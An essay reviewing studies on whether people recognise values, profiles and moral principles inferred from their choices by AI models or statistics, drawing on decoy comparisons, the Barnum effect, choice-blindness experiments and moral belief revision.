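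After each choice, 297 of the participants saw three statements that the program had inferred from it, such as "You prioritize moral integrity." Of these participants, 146 could affirm or remove each statement, and the other 151 could move it along a five-step scale from "downplay" to "prioritize". At the end, all 297 compared two profiles of themselves, one that the program had built from their choices alone and one that it had built from their choices and corrections.

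Both groups preferred the profile that used their corrections. On a six-point scale centred on zero, the average preference was 0.47 points for those who could affirm or remove statements and 0.64 for those who could re-rate them. The corrections also helped the model predict choices it hadn't seen, by 4.5 and 2.3 percentage points, after the researchers had tuned how much weight to give them. With the settings used during the experiment, which produced the profiles people saw, the gains were only 1.8 and 1.1 points, and the second was too small to distinguish from chance.

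Preference and accuracy diverged more in a parallel experiment with 449 people choosing films. Participants preferred the corrected profiles by 1.07 and 1.37 points, about twice as much as with the dilemmas, but the corrections did not measurably improve prediction at the settings used in the experiment. Tuning those settings produced a gain for people who re-rated statements but not for those who affirmed or removed them. People can therefore prefer a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better than the alternative.

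They may have recognised something true that a test on so few choices missed, or they may have liked the corrected profile because it repeated what they had just told the program. With the dilemmas, vanity could also play a part. The low end of the moral integrity dimension stands for compromising one's ethics for convenience or gain, and few people would keep a statement that they "downplay moral integrity", whatever their choices suggested. Removing such statements would make the profile more pleasant to read without making it more accurate.

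People seem to be better judges when they can check a concrete prediction. The remaining 153 participants in the dilemma experiment rated predictions instead of statements, one from each of two models, on two different pairs of actions. The first model used the ten named dimensions, and the second used ten random directions in the same data. Both models had learned from the participant's own choices, but the first predicted unseen choices better by 8.1 percentage points, and participants rated its predictions 1.46 points higher on average. To judge a prediction, a person only has to ask what they would choose in that case, whereas judging a statement like "You prioritize moral integrity" means summing up their whole outlook.

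The study still leaves out important parts of the procedure. Its statements describe how much weight a person gives to a consideration, but don't settle what is right or wrong. Two people could both affirm that they prioritise moral integrity while one condemns the white lie about a gift and the other permits it. None of the three preregistered hypotheses concerned whether people would change a choice after reading what it implied about them. Both profiles came from the participant's own answers, so neither could serve as a decoy.

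### Why the rates can't be compared

The table brings the main results together.

| Study | What people saw | Could they edit it? | What the researchers asked or counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klingefjord and colleagues | A card based on their interview | Yes, until satisfied | Whether they reached a card | 97% did |
| Same trial | A merged card, often first written for someone else | Yes, in the chat | Whether it represented them well | 95% said yes |
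| Same trial | The whole process | Not applicable | Whether they felt well represented | 89.1% said yes |
| Same trial | Their value between two neighbours in the graph | No | Whether its position was fair | 89% said yes |
| Lee and colleagues | A model learned from their choices and rules they wrote | Yes, in earlier sessions | Which better represented their thinking | 10 of 15 chose the learned model |
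| Wojtowicz and colleagues, dilemmas | Profiles with and without their corrections | Yes, through the statements | Which profile they preferred | Corrected profile, by 0.47 and 0.64 points |

The table's 97% and 67% measure different things, so they don't show that values cards are more accurate than learned models. The first is the share of people who finished an interview with a card, and the second is the share who picked one of two models over the other. Participants in the food study had to choose a model even if they thought both were poor. One participant's learned model matched only 56% of their new choices, barely better than chance.

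If people can edit a statement until they like it, nearly everyone who keeps going will end up accepting something. Suppose the person with eight verdicts about lying reads the serious-harm principle, adds an exception for sparing feelings over something trivial, and accepts it. A study that records only the final answer counts this as a success for the extractor, even though the extractor's original principle got the gift case wrong. It would be more informative to report the share of people who accept the first draft and what the others changed.

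Courtesy may also raise the figures. Participants in the values card trial wrote that they were honoured to take part and happy to help improve ChatGPT, and people who feel that way may be reluctant to call the result wrong. In the food study, neutral labels stopped participants from favouring a method by name, but each participant still sat with a researcher who had spent hours helping to build the models.

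Some people also tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which can bias answers to any question that asks whether a card represents you well. Asking people to choose between two models or two profiles avoids this problem because "yes" isn't one of the answers, but it can't show whether they accept the one they chose.

Eight of the 23 participants in the food study dropped out before the final choice, citing changes in their schedules or jobs. Had they stayed, the share choosing the learned model could have been anywhere from 43% to 78%. The eight participants' learned models fitted their answers well, at 82% on average, so there is no sign that bad models drove them away. The final algorithm still used the models of all 23 participants to vote on donations, although these eight had never confirmed that the models represented them.

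A rejection can be just as hard to interpret. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people reviewed personal information that a language model had inferred from their own ChatGPT histories. Whether they found an inference acceptable depended on its content, how the model had produced it, and where it might go. Someone might therefore reject an accurate statement about their values because they don't want a company to have it.

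All of these problems would matter less if the studies had included a comparison statement. Language models can write a plausible explanation for almost any choice. Clifford and colleagues' prompt gives a model two replies, labels one "preferred" and asks for principles that explain why. If someone swapped the labels, the model would presumably explain the opposite preference just as fluently. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) similarly inferred one description of a user from the reply that people chose and another from the reply they rejected. Three PhD-level raters found both kinds plausible, though they thought the descriptions based on rejected replies would fit slightly fewer people. The raters had not made the choices themselves, but the result suggests that a statement can easily sound right, and a vague, flattering one might sound right to nearly anyone.

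How strongly a "yes" supports a description depends on how often people also accept incorrect descriptions, which none of the studies in the table measured. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an extractor describes people correctly half the time, and 90% of those it describes correctly say yes. If 80% of the people it describes incorrectly also say yes, a "yes" raises the chance that the description is correct from 50% to only 53%. If just 30% of them say yes, it raises the chance to 75%.

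## Blind comparisons between a person's own principles and others

Researchers can test whether a person's agreement with a description is informative by mixing descriptions based on that person's responses with others that aren't, hiding which is which, and seeing whether the person can tell them apart. No one seems to have done this with principles induced from moral verdicts. In the closest studies, people did better than chance but also rated unrelated descriptions fairly highly.

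### One description for everyone

The psychologist Bertram Forer showed how high those marks can go. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), he gave 39 students in his introductory psychology class a test about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it, but all 39 sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

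The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. The average was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. All but one said they tended to be self-critical, but only 12 said some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. Forer took it as a sign of gullibility. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, object that people accept many of these statements because they are true and there is nothing to compare them with. The students' mistake was to treat the sketch as evidence that the test worked, not to call themselves self-critical. All but one of them, including a student who had accepted only five of the statements, rated the test itself at 4 or 5.

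A moral version might read, "You believe that honesty matters, but you know that kindness sometimes matters more." The person with eight verdicts about lying would probably accept it, and so would many people who disagree with them about the gift or the dying patient. The sentence doesn't settle any of the eight cases, so no verdict can contradict it. An extractor tuned to maximise acceptance might learn to write sentences like this.

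Introducing an extracted principle with "here is the principle behind your judgments" can make people more likely to accept it, because it tells them that the principle is theirs. In most of the experiments that Dickson and Kelly review, people rated a general personality sketch as more accurate when told it was specifically for them than when told it was true of people in general. People also accepted favourable sketches more readily than unfavourable ones.

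People can notice that a description is trivial if asked. In a 1984 experiment, Harris and Greene gave people generic feedback, their genuine results from a personality inventory, or the reverse of those results. People rated the generic feedback as more accurate than the genuine results but less individual. A decoy can therefore score higher than a true description if people rate only accuracy. Anyone testing induced principles should also ask participants whether the principle would fit most other people just as well.

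People also believe invented predictions that they think come from AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 238 people answered questionnaires about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their future investing that were supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology, but the researchers had made them all up. Participants found the AI predictions highly believable, and those who believed them more also tended to believe the other two kinds more.

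Eunhae Lee's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), gave half of its participants, chosen at random, positive predictions and the other half negative ones. It reports that people rated the positive predictions as more valid, reliable, useful and personalised. Because assignment was random, the positive predictions can't have suited their readers better to begin with, so people were responding to the good news. Neither this study nor Forer's included genuine predictions for comparison, so they show that people accept decoys but not whether people would have preferred genuine ones.

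### Why the gap matters more than the rate

Suppose 85% of people accept the principle that an extractor induced from their verdicts. We can't interpret that figure without knowing how many of them would also accept a decoy.

| | Decoy accepted by 75% | Decoy accepted by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between own principle and decoy | 10 points | 55 points |
| Share who would accept their own principle and reject the decoy | 10% to 25% | 55% to 70% |

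The second row follows from simple arithmetic. If 85% accept their own principle and 75% accept the decoy, at least 10% must accept the first and reject the second, and at most 25% can, because only 25% reject the decoy. For the rest of the sample, there is no evidence that it mattered whose verdicts the principle came from. If only 30% accept the decoy, more than half of the sample must accept their own principle and reject the decoy, even though the share accepting their own principle is still 85%.

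Courtesy and a general habit of agreeing raise the acceptance rates for both a person's own principles and others, so comparing the two rates removes much of the distortion, but not all of it. If 98% of people accepted any principle out of politeness, the gap would almost vanish even if they could easily tell which principle was theirs. A rating scale, or a choice between two principles, would then reveal more than a yes-or-no question.

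Detecting a small difference also takes many people. If people in one group see their own principles and people in another see decoys, a study would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 85% and 75%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 85% and 30%, about a dozen people per group would be enough.

### Answers written on a person's behalf

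The month-long chatbot study by Yun and colleagues included decoys. Its 20 participants, mostly in their early twenties, came from the researchers' personal and professional networks. They each sent an average of about 159 messages to "Day", a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to behave like a good friend, without mentioning values. Participants also completed a standard 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, such as achievement and tradition, and wrote three questions for vetting a new friend, such as "What does love mean to you?"

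In one part of the researchers' method, the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, a model answered five questions as if it were the participant. Three were the participant's own, one was about wealth and the responsibilities of the wealthy, and one was about whether community or individual freedom matters more. Participants saw four unlabelled answers to each question and rated them from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me".

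| What the model based its answer on | Participant's own questions | Wealth | Community or freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.83 | 4.80 | 4.95 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.62 | 4.85 | 4.50 |
| Random values | 3.70 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| Values opposite to the participant's | 2.27 | 2.85 | 3.10 |

On the participants' own questions, the answers based on their chats beat the opposite answers by 2.56 points and the random ones by 1.13. The comparison with random answers is more useful, because an opposite answer is easy to rule out. Some opposite answers were also recognizable by their style. In one published set, three answers are chatty and the opposite one begins a claim with "I would posit". The random answers scored close to the middle of the scale, and two participants explained that these were general enough to suit almost any values, much like Forer's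 sketch.

The answers based on chats had their own advantage because the model could copy how participants wrote and mention personal details, such as a fear of heights. The researchers acknowledge that participants could therefore have rated an answer highly because it matched their views or because it sounded like them.

The questionnaire-based answers are a fairer comparison with the random ones, because the model worked only from a set of value scores in both cases. Participants still rated the questionnaire-based answers higher, by 0.92 points on their own questions, 1.30 on wealth and 1.15 on community. The true size of the difference is uncertain, because there were only 20 participants and their ratings varied widely. Even so, this is probably the best available evidence that people can recognise their own values in model-written text.

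Participants also compared two charts of their 19 values without knowing where each came from. One showed their own questionnaire answers, and the other showed answers a model had predicted from their chats. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) thought the chart of their own answers represented them better. Among the five who preferred the model's chart, one realised she had misread some of the questions, and another said she tended to choose answers in the middle. So a person's own answers are not always the best record of their values.

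Other results from the study are harder to interpret. Participants explored a graph of topics drawn from their chats and, on average, rated their agreement that it accurately represented their values at 3.95 out of 5. Nobody saw a stranger's graph for comparison, so this rating has the same weakness as the 4.26 that Forer's students gave their sketch. The 13 people who left convinced that AI can understand human values were judging the technology, much as Forer's students judged his test. They had somewhat better grounds because they had just seen it produce answers they preferred to random ones.

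After choosing between the charts, participants could read the model's reasons for each answer. One man had rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." Yet when he had chosen blind, he had picked the chart based on his own answers. Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. They are probably right, because few people discuss national security with a friendly chatbot, so not mentioning it is weak evidence that they don't care about it.

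Reading the explanations helped other people. One participant realised that he had misunderstood several questions, which is a good reason to change an answer. But once people have read an argument for a description, they may prefer it only because the argument persuaded them, so a blind comparison needs to come before they read the argument.

### Picking out one's own decision policy

Psychologists who study expert judgment have been extracting rules from people's decisions for decades, using statistics instead of language models. As in the food donation study, a person judges many cases, and a statistical method called regression estimates how much weight they gave each fact. Researchers call these weights the person's policy. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty showed people an array of policies and asked them to find their own, first in 1989 and again in *The assessment of self-insight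 in judgment policies* (1992).

Reilly and Doherty's participants were surprisingly good at recognising their own weights, and much better at this than at stating them, which they did no better than people in earlier research. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reviews that research and explains that people stated their weights badly. For 13 stockbrokers choosing shares, the correlation between stated and inferred weights was only 0.34.

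In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, Harries and colleagues (2000) later measured this in 32 British family doctors. The doctors had earlier made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level, and had rated how important each fact was to them. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts, one showing the weights inferred from their own decisions and 11 showing those of other doctors, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own policy. Their picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. When the charts instead showed the importance ratings each doctor had given, the figure was 50%.

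If doctors picked their own chart 48% of the time and spread their other picks over 11 decoys, they picked each decoy about 23% of the time on average, a gap of 25 points. The same result would appear if about three in ten doctors knew their own chart and everyone else guessed. This is real recognition, but about half of the doctors chose three charts that all belonged to other people.

Doctors recognised the weights a program had inferred about as often as those they had stated. That is encouraging for induced principles, since people never put those into words themselves. People might recognise their stated weights just because they remember them, and some of Reilly and Doherty's participants did remember particular numbers they had given. Memory is a less likely explanation for the doctors, who saw bar charts after ten months, and it can't easily explain how they recognised weights they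 had never supplied.

Newell and Shanks take these studies as evidence that people know their own minds better than psychologists had thought. Clare Harries was less optimistic in her earlier doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), where she rejected the idea that doctors have insight into their policies but can't state it. On average, only about four of the available facts influenced a doctor's decisions, and doctors overrated the importance of some of the others.

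Harries also recorded which facts doctors chose to look up before deciding. Among 19 doctors, the importance ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with how often they looked up each fact, but only 0.46 with how much it affected their decisions. They seemed to know what they paid attention to better than what influenced their decisions. Similarly, someone judging lies might recognise the right-to-know principle because they always think about rights, even if something else, such as sympathy for the liar, usually determines their verdict.

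She had left ten other doctors out of that comparison because their weights seemed to have changed between two sets of cases. If policies can change like this, some of the doctors who failed to pick out their chart ten months later may have done so because it no longer described them.

The statistical description may also be wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, notes that when a stated policy and an inferred one disagree, either may be a poor model of the person. Regression usually fits a simple weighted sum, which failed to capture how half of the participants in the kidney interviews decided. Ikomi and Guion, in a study described by Newell and Shanks, used structured interviews to draw out the policies of 19 flight instructors. For 12 of them, the stated policy predicted their judgments better than the fitted weights did. A verbal description can sometimes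 capture a rule that weights miss, although the instructors in this study supplied the descriptions themselves.

### Decoys close to the person's view

How much a comparison can show depends on the decoy. For the person with eight verdicts about lying, an opposite decoy might be "Lying is fine whenever it pays." Rejecting it shows little beyond the fact that they read it. Yet some people fail even this kind of test with personality profiles. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1979 study in which Greene and colleagues showed students their real profile and its inverse. Final-year and graduate students reliably picked the real one. Second-year students did not in the first experiment, and did only slightly better than chance in the second.

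A principle induced from a stranger's verdicts is a decoy that is harder to tell from the person's own principle, especially if the same extractor writes both in the same style. But strangers often agree about right and wrong, which may be why so many participants in Moral Graph Elicitation accepted values cards that GPT-4 had written for somebody else. A person who accepts a stranger's principle hasn't made a mistake if the stranger shares their view. The doctors' test has the same complication, because a colleague's chart might look much like a doctor's own.

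The serious-harm principle would be a very close decoy for someone whose induced principle is the right-to-know one, because the two differ on only one of the eight verdicts, the one about the gift. Suppose researchers showed both principles to many people who had given these eight verdicts, without reminding them of their answers, and most chose the right-to-know principle. Flattery and vagueness would be poor explanations, since neither principle flatters the reader and both are equally specific. The researchers would still have to rule out a general preference for talk of rights by showing the same pair to people who had condemned the white lie.

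If people accepted both principles, the result would be much harder to interpret. They might agree with anything, or hold a loose view about lying that either principle expresses well enough. One of Yun and colleagues' participants gave 6 out of 6 to both the answer based on his chats and its supposed opposite, and said that they didn't contradict each other. People might also check only a few cases. Someone who tests the serious-harm principle against three of their eight verdicts, picked at random, has a five in eight chance of missing the gift case.

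Several decoys would help separate these explanations. The researchers could hold back some of a person's verdicts and count how many each decoy gets wrong. If people accept a decoy that gets one verdict wrong as readily as their own principle, but reject one that gets half wrong, they are comparing principles with their own views, but only roughly. If they accept all the decoys at the same rate, their "yes" to the induced principle is almost no evidence that the principle is theirs.

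Even a large gap would show only that people recognise a principle, not that they approve of it. A doctor might correctly pick out her own chart and still wish she prescribed differently. People can also prefer a decoy for good reasons. Suppose the person with eight verdicts reads the serious-harm principle, finds it more convincing than the right-to-know one, and decides the white lie was wrong after all. A blind comparison would count this as a failure to recognise their own principle, but it could equally be a considered revision of the kind reflective equilibrium allows.

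## Experiments that show people views they did not express

Someone who accepts a principle that an extractor wrote for a stranger may simply agree with the stranger. Psychologists have a stricter test, in which they ask a person for an answer, secretly change it, and present it as the person's own. This is a form of false feedback. Because the psychologists know what the person said moments earlier, they know that the altered answer misreports it.

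Petter Johansson and colleagues introduced the method in 2005, using pairs of photographs of women. As *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts, participants chose the more attractive face, and the experimenter handed them the picture and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after questioning at the end. Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the rejected face. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

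In the studies of values cards and charts, many of the people who agreed with what they were shown were probably right. In a choice-blindness experiment, people who agree can't be recognising their earlier answer, because they are shown one they didn't give. The acceptance rate therefore measures how often people agree for other reasons, such as trust in the experimenter, a hazy memory or a change of mind.

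### Reversed moral answers

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral views. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked each to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). For 81 people, the statements were general principles, for example that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The other 79 rated statements about issues in the Swedish news, such as whether to forbid large-scale government email surveillance intended to fight crime and terrorism.

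The survey was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page, exposing reversed versions of the same statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance now seemed to have given a 9 to permitting it.

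Participants then read three of their answers aloud, including two reversed ones. The experimenter restated each view ("so you do agree that...?") and asked for the participant's reasons. Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as corrected if the participant showed any sign of noticing it, or said in the debriefing that something had felt wrong.

People corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, so they accepted slightly over half of all the reversals. A larger share of participants, 69%, accepted at least one, because most had two chances to do so.

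The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice the change. Yet even when they had chosen a 1 or a 9, so that the reversal moved their answer from one end of the scale to the other, they missed 31% of the changes. People who described themselves as having strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice than others.

Hall and colleagues expected people to miss more reversals of principles than of issues, because abstract statements leave more room for exceptions. People noticed fewer of the reversed principles at the time (34%) than of the reversed issues (49%). But politically active people were especially good at noticing reversed issues, and no clear difference remained once the researchers accounted for this. With only about 270 usable reversals, the study would probably have missed a true difference of ten percentage points, so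 it can't rule out an effect of abstraction.

Many participants also argued for the view they had been shown. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, read transcripts of the explanations and judged where each explanation belonged on the nine-point scale. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that at least one explanation supported the opposite of their original answer.

Some reversals did not strictly contradict the original statements. One principle was that being moral means following society's rules rather than weighing consequences, and its reversal was that being moral means weighing consequences regardless of the rules. Someone who thinks both matter could consistently disagree with both. This probably explains little of the result, because the principle about harming the innocent did directly contradict its reversal, and Hall and colleagues found no difference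 in correction rates between the statements.

### A flattering summary of altered answers

Strandberg, Olson and colleagues came closer to testing an induced principle in *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) by giving people a general description based on their altered answers. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, 122 people in and around New York compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as trustworthiness and experience, by marking a line between the candidates' pictures. For 69 of these people, the experimenter secretly copied the answers onto a slip of paper, moved many of the marks towards the middle, and pasted the slip over the originals.

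When the experimenter asked about some of the altered answers, participants corrected only 12% of them. The experimenter and participant then added up the answers, and the experimenter told nearly all of these participants that most of their answers were "open-minded". 94% of this group gave reasons for their overall score, compared with 90% of a control group who were explaining their real scores. One man who had strongly favoured Trump now said he didn't really stand for either candidate.

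Strandberg and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 498 people. For 405 of them, the software altered five of their 12 answers and then asked them to check all 12. These participants corrected 41% of the changes, and more than 70% of both Clinton and Trump supporters then justified the description of themselves as open-minded.

The description, "open-minded", was easy to like, and the researchers suggest that people might have responded differently to "wishy-washy". The online version called everyone at least "somewhat open-minded", even those who gave no neutral answers, so it did not test whether people would accept an unwelcome description.

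Defending the description also didn't change what people thought of the candidates overall. In New York, they rated each candidate's competence about the same as the control group did, and online their preference between the two did not differ measurably. People can apparently explain why a description fits them without changing their other judgments to match it.

### Swapped choices between chatbot replies

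People objected even less often in an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one, as people do when they produce training data for language models. Four times per person, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. They did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

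Wu also used language models to sort the justifications by which reply they matched:

| What the person wrote | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Reasons that matched the reply they had chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen reply gave |
| Reasons that matched the swapped reply | 21% | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped reply contained |
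| Reasons too vague to match either | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the swapped reply. For example, one worker who had chosen a reply linking Lucifer with the planet Venus then praised the swapped reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". A larger share of justifications matched the original choice, perhaps because people wrote from memory and barely looked at the text in front of them. The 91% figure therefore measures how often people stayed silent about the swap, and overstates how often they adopted the new choice.

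Unfamiliar text may have made the swaps harder to catch. Many of Hall and colleagues' participants had probably thought about government surveillance before. Wu's participants had just read two replies on a subject they might not care about, and they couldn't compare the replies because the next page showed only one. Many of their preferences may also have been weak, and so easy to forget. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

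The two studies also counted detections differently. Wu required an explicit statement that the reply was the wrong one, whereas Hall and colleagues accepted any sign of noticing, including suspicions that people first mentioned in the debriefing.

Clifford and colleagues induced their lists of principles from choices like these. If people hardly remember which reply they preferred, a principle that fits their choices may not describe anything they care about.

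### What a missed swap means

Hall and colleagues conclude that moral attitudes are more flexible than surveys suggest. They are reluctant to say that people who didn't notice their answers had been reversed had no real attitudes, because that would imply that half of Swedes had no real views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also doubt that the original ratings were just poor measurements, since the undetected reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. The experimenters gave no arguments for either side, so participants who defended the reversed view may have talked themselves into it. If so, the opinion they reported was real but newly formed.

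Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, propose a less dramatic explanation, that people often notice the swap and say nothing. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer that swapped eight of their choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Later, the researchers told them about the swaps and showed them a sheet with all 30 pairs of photographs. Participants then picked out 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, and rarely picked out pairs that had not been swapped.

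Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they didn't report. Ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One had said something like "Huh? I did not choose that" before explaining the choice anyway.

In a second experiment, 23 people chose between faces, and picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Grassi and colleagues combine the two results to estimate that people had noticed about 65% of all unreported swaps, although the results for photographs and faces were very different. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate may also be too high, because someone who remembers which picture they chose can work out afterwards that the computer must have swapped it, even if they didn't notice at the time.

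Whether people speak up also depends on how much they trust the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, staged a computer crash while 53 students were choosing between faces. An actor playing a researcher then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had seen the incompetent researcher pressed a button marked "I chose the other card", compared with 11% of those who had seen the competent one. By the last swap, the figures were 30% and 15%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

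An incompetent researcher might make people look more carefully, but he can't improve their memory of a face they have already chosen. In two further experiments, people learned about the researchers' competence beforehand. Those who expected incompetence also complained slightly more often when nothing had changed, which suggests they had become more willing to report a problem, not just better at spotting one.

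Politeness is a less convincing explanation for the moral survey. People who were only going along with the experimenter could have given vague reasons, but many argued clearly for the opposite of their original view. After the experimenter showed them how the trick worked, they claimed to have noticed only another 11% of the reversed principles and 1% of the reversed issues. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that false feedback could cause shifts in people's political attitudes that lasted beyond the moment they accepted it, which is hard to explain by politeness alone.

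Still, people may sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* that participants in Argentina were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they didn't detect the change. They call this "unconscious detection of self-deception".

Poor memory and inattention must also account for some missed swaps. In Grassi and colleagues' experiments, participants objected more often when they had been confident in their choice, and they identified swapped photographs much better than swapped faces. Inattention is a less likely explanation when someone reads a reversed moral statement aloud, hears the experimenter repeat it, and then argues for it.

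All of these explanations are probably true of some people. In the moral survey, the evidence suggests that many of the people who argued for the reversed position really did change their view, though perhaps only briefly. It doesn't show that everyone who stayed silent had changed their mind.

### From altered answers to induced principles

These experiments give some reason to worry about induced principles, because people seem to treat a record of their answers as evidence of what they think. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues suggest that their New York participants inferred, probably without being aware of it, that since they appeared to have written the answers, either the answers reflected their real attitudes or they had made several large mistakes. An extractor can prompt a similar inference with better evidence, since it can show people verdicts they really did give.

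False feedback can change people's stated attitudes even when it is presented as an inference. Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2023), in *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic*, convinced 59 people that a fake machine could read their deep-seated attitudes from their brains. The machine then gave them randomly assigned feedback about their attitude to charity. About 80% came up with explanations for the feedback, and their stated attitudes shifted to match it, although their donations did not. However, these participants believed the machine had direct access to their minds, which would be a much stronger basis for inferring what someone thinks than the eight verdicts a language model has read.

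People can also object more easily to an induced principle than to a swapped answer, because the principle is openly someone else's interpretation. To reject a swapped answer, which is supposed to be their own, they have to admit a mistake or suspect the experimenter. The higher correction rate in the online study of US voters fits this idea, since people know that software makes errors and the instructions asked them to check their answers. But the two versions differed in other ways too, including that the online participants didn't have to defend each altered answer aloud and that the election was closer.

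How designers invite people to object may matter. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018), warning people that errors might occur helped them detect swaps faster but didn't help them detect more. A general notice that AI can make mistakes might therefore do little, whereas asking someone directly whether a principle is theirs makes looking for errors part of the task. Johansson and colleagues expected most of their participants to spot the swapped faces immediately if told to look for them.

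But objecting to an induced principle can require more thought. To catch a reversed answer, people only have to remember what they said about that statement. The person with eight verdicts about lying has no earlier opinion on the serious-harm principle to compare it with. To see the problem, they have to work out that the principle condemns the white lie about the gift and remember that they permitted that lie. The acceptance rates from choice-blindness experiments could therefore be higher or lower than the rates for induced principles.

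The results apply more directly if an extractor misreports a person's verdicts while explaining its principle. Suppose the same person reads in the explanation, "You said it was wrong to lie about the gift." This is false feedback about a moral judgment, much like the reversals in Hall and colleagues' survey, where people missed about half. If the person believes it, the serious-harm principle will seem to fit all eight of their verdicts, and they will not learn that there was a conflict to resolve. Showing the original verdicts beside the principle would make this mistake much easier to catch.

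## Experiments on conflicts between principles and cases

If the person with eight verdicts about lying does notice that the serious-harm principle condemns the white lie they permitted, they can change the verdict, change the principle or leave the two in conflict. Psychologists have found signs of all three responses, mostly in experiments about killing one person to save several. But the researchers chose the principles themselves instead of inducing them from participants' own verdicts, and in some experiments participants saw only cases. The results therefore show how people handle such conflicts in general, but not what they do when someone tells them the principle is already theirs.

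### One case against a principle

Most people agree with the principle that, when lives are at stake, one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people also think it would be wrong to kill someone for their organs, even to save five dying patients. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether judging the transplant case would make people agree less with the principle.

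They recruited 195 people online and asked them to judge six short stories. One group finished with the transplant case, and a control group never saw it. Everyone then used a slider running from "completely disagree" to "completely agree" to rate six statements, starting with the principle about saving lives. The slider showed no numbers, which made it hard to remember a rating and repeat it. About six hours later, 67 of the participants came back, judged four unrelated stories and rated the principle again.

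Among those who came back, the transplant group agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 six hours later. Both differences are fairly large for a single short story.

People might have lowered their ratings only to look consistent with the verdict they had just given. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which some participants did not see the principle until hours after the transplant case. Of the 373 people who began it, 117 provided usable data for both parts. The table shows how often a randomly chosen member of the control group would agree with the principle more than a randomly chosen member of the transplant group. A figure of 50% would mean no difference. The figures for the first experiment were converted from the standard deviations above, assuming that the ratings follow a bell curve.

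| | Asked at once | Same people, asked again after six hours | Asked only after six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 71% | 66% | Not tested |
| Second experiment | 82% | 80% | 67% |

The difference remained among people who had not been asked about the principle at the time. Horne and colleagues conclude that people revised their view spontaneously while thinking about the transplant case. The effect looks weaker in the last column, but with only about 26 people in each of those groups, that could easily be chance. If the weakening is real, giving the principle a low rating straight away may have helped the new view last. This would matter for induced principles, because the person always records an answer on the spot.

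Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the "revision" is a difference between two groups. We can't tell how many people changed their minds, or whether anyone went from accepting the principle to rejecting it. About two-thirds of the participants also did not return, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did.

The researchers admit that some people may not have thought of "whatever means necessary" as including killing an innocent person. The transplant case would have shown these people what the sentence implied, so they could have lowered their rating without changing any moral view. The same could happen with an induced principle. Someone might accept "Lying is permissible only to prevent serious harm" and then reconsider when they remember that praising an ugly scarf is a lie.

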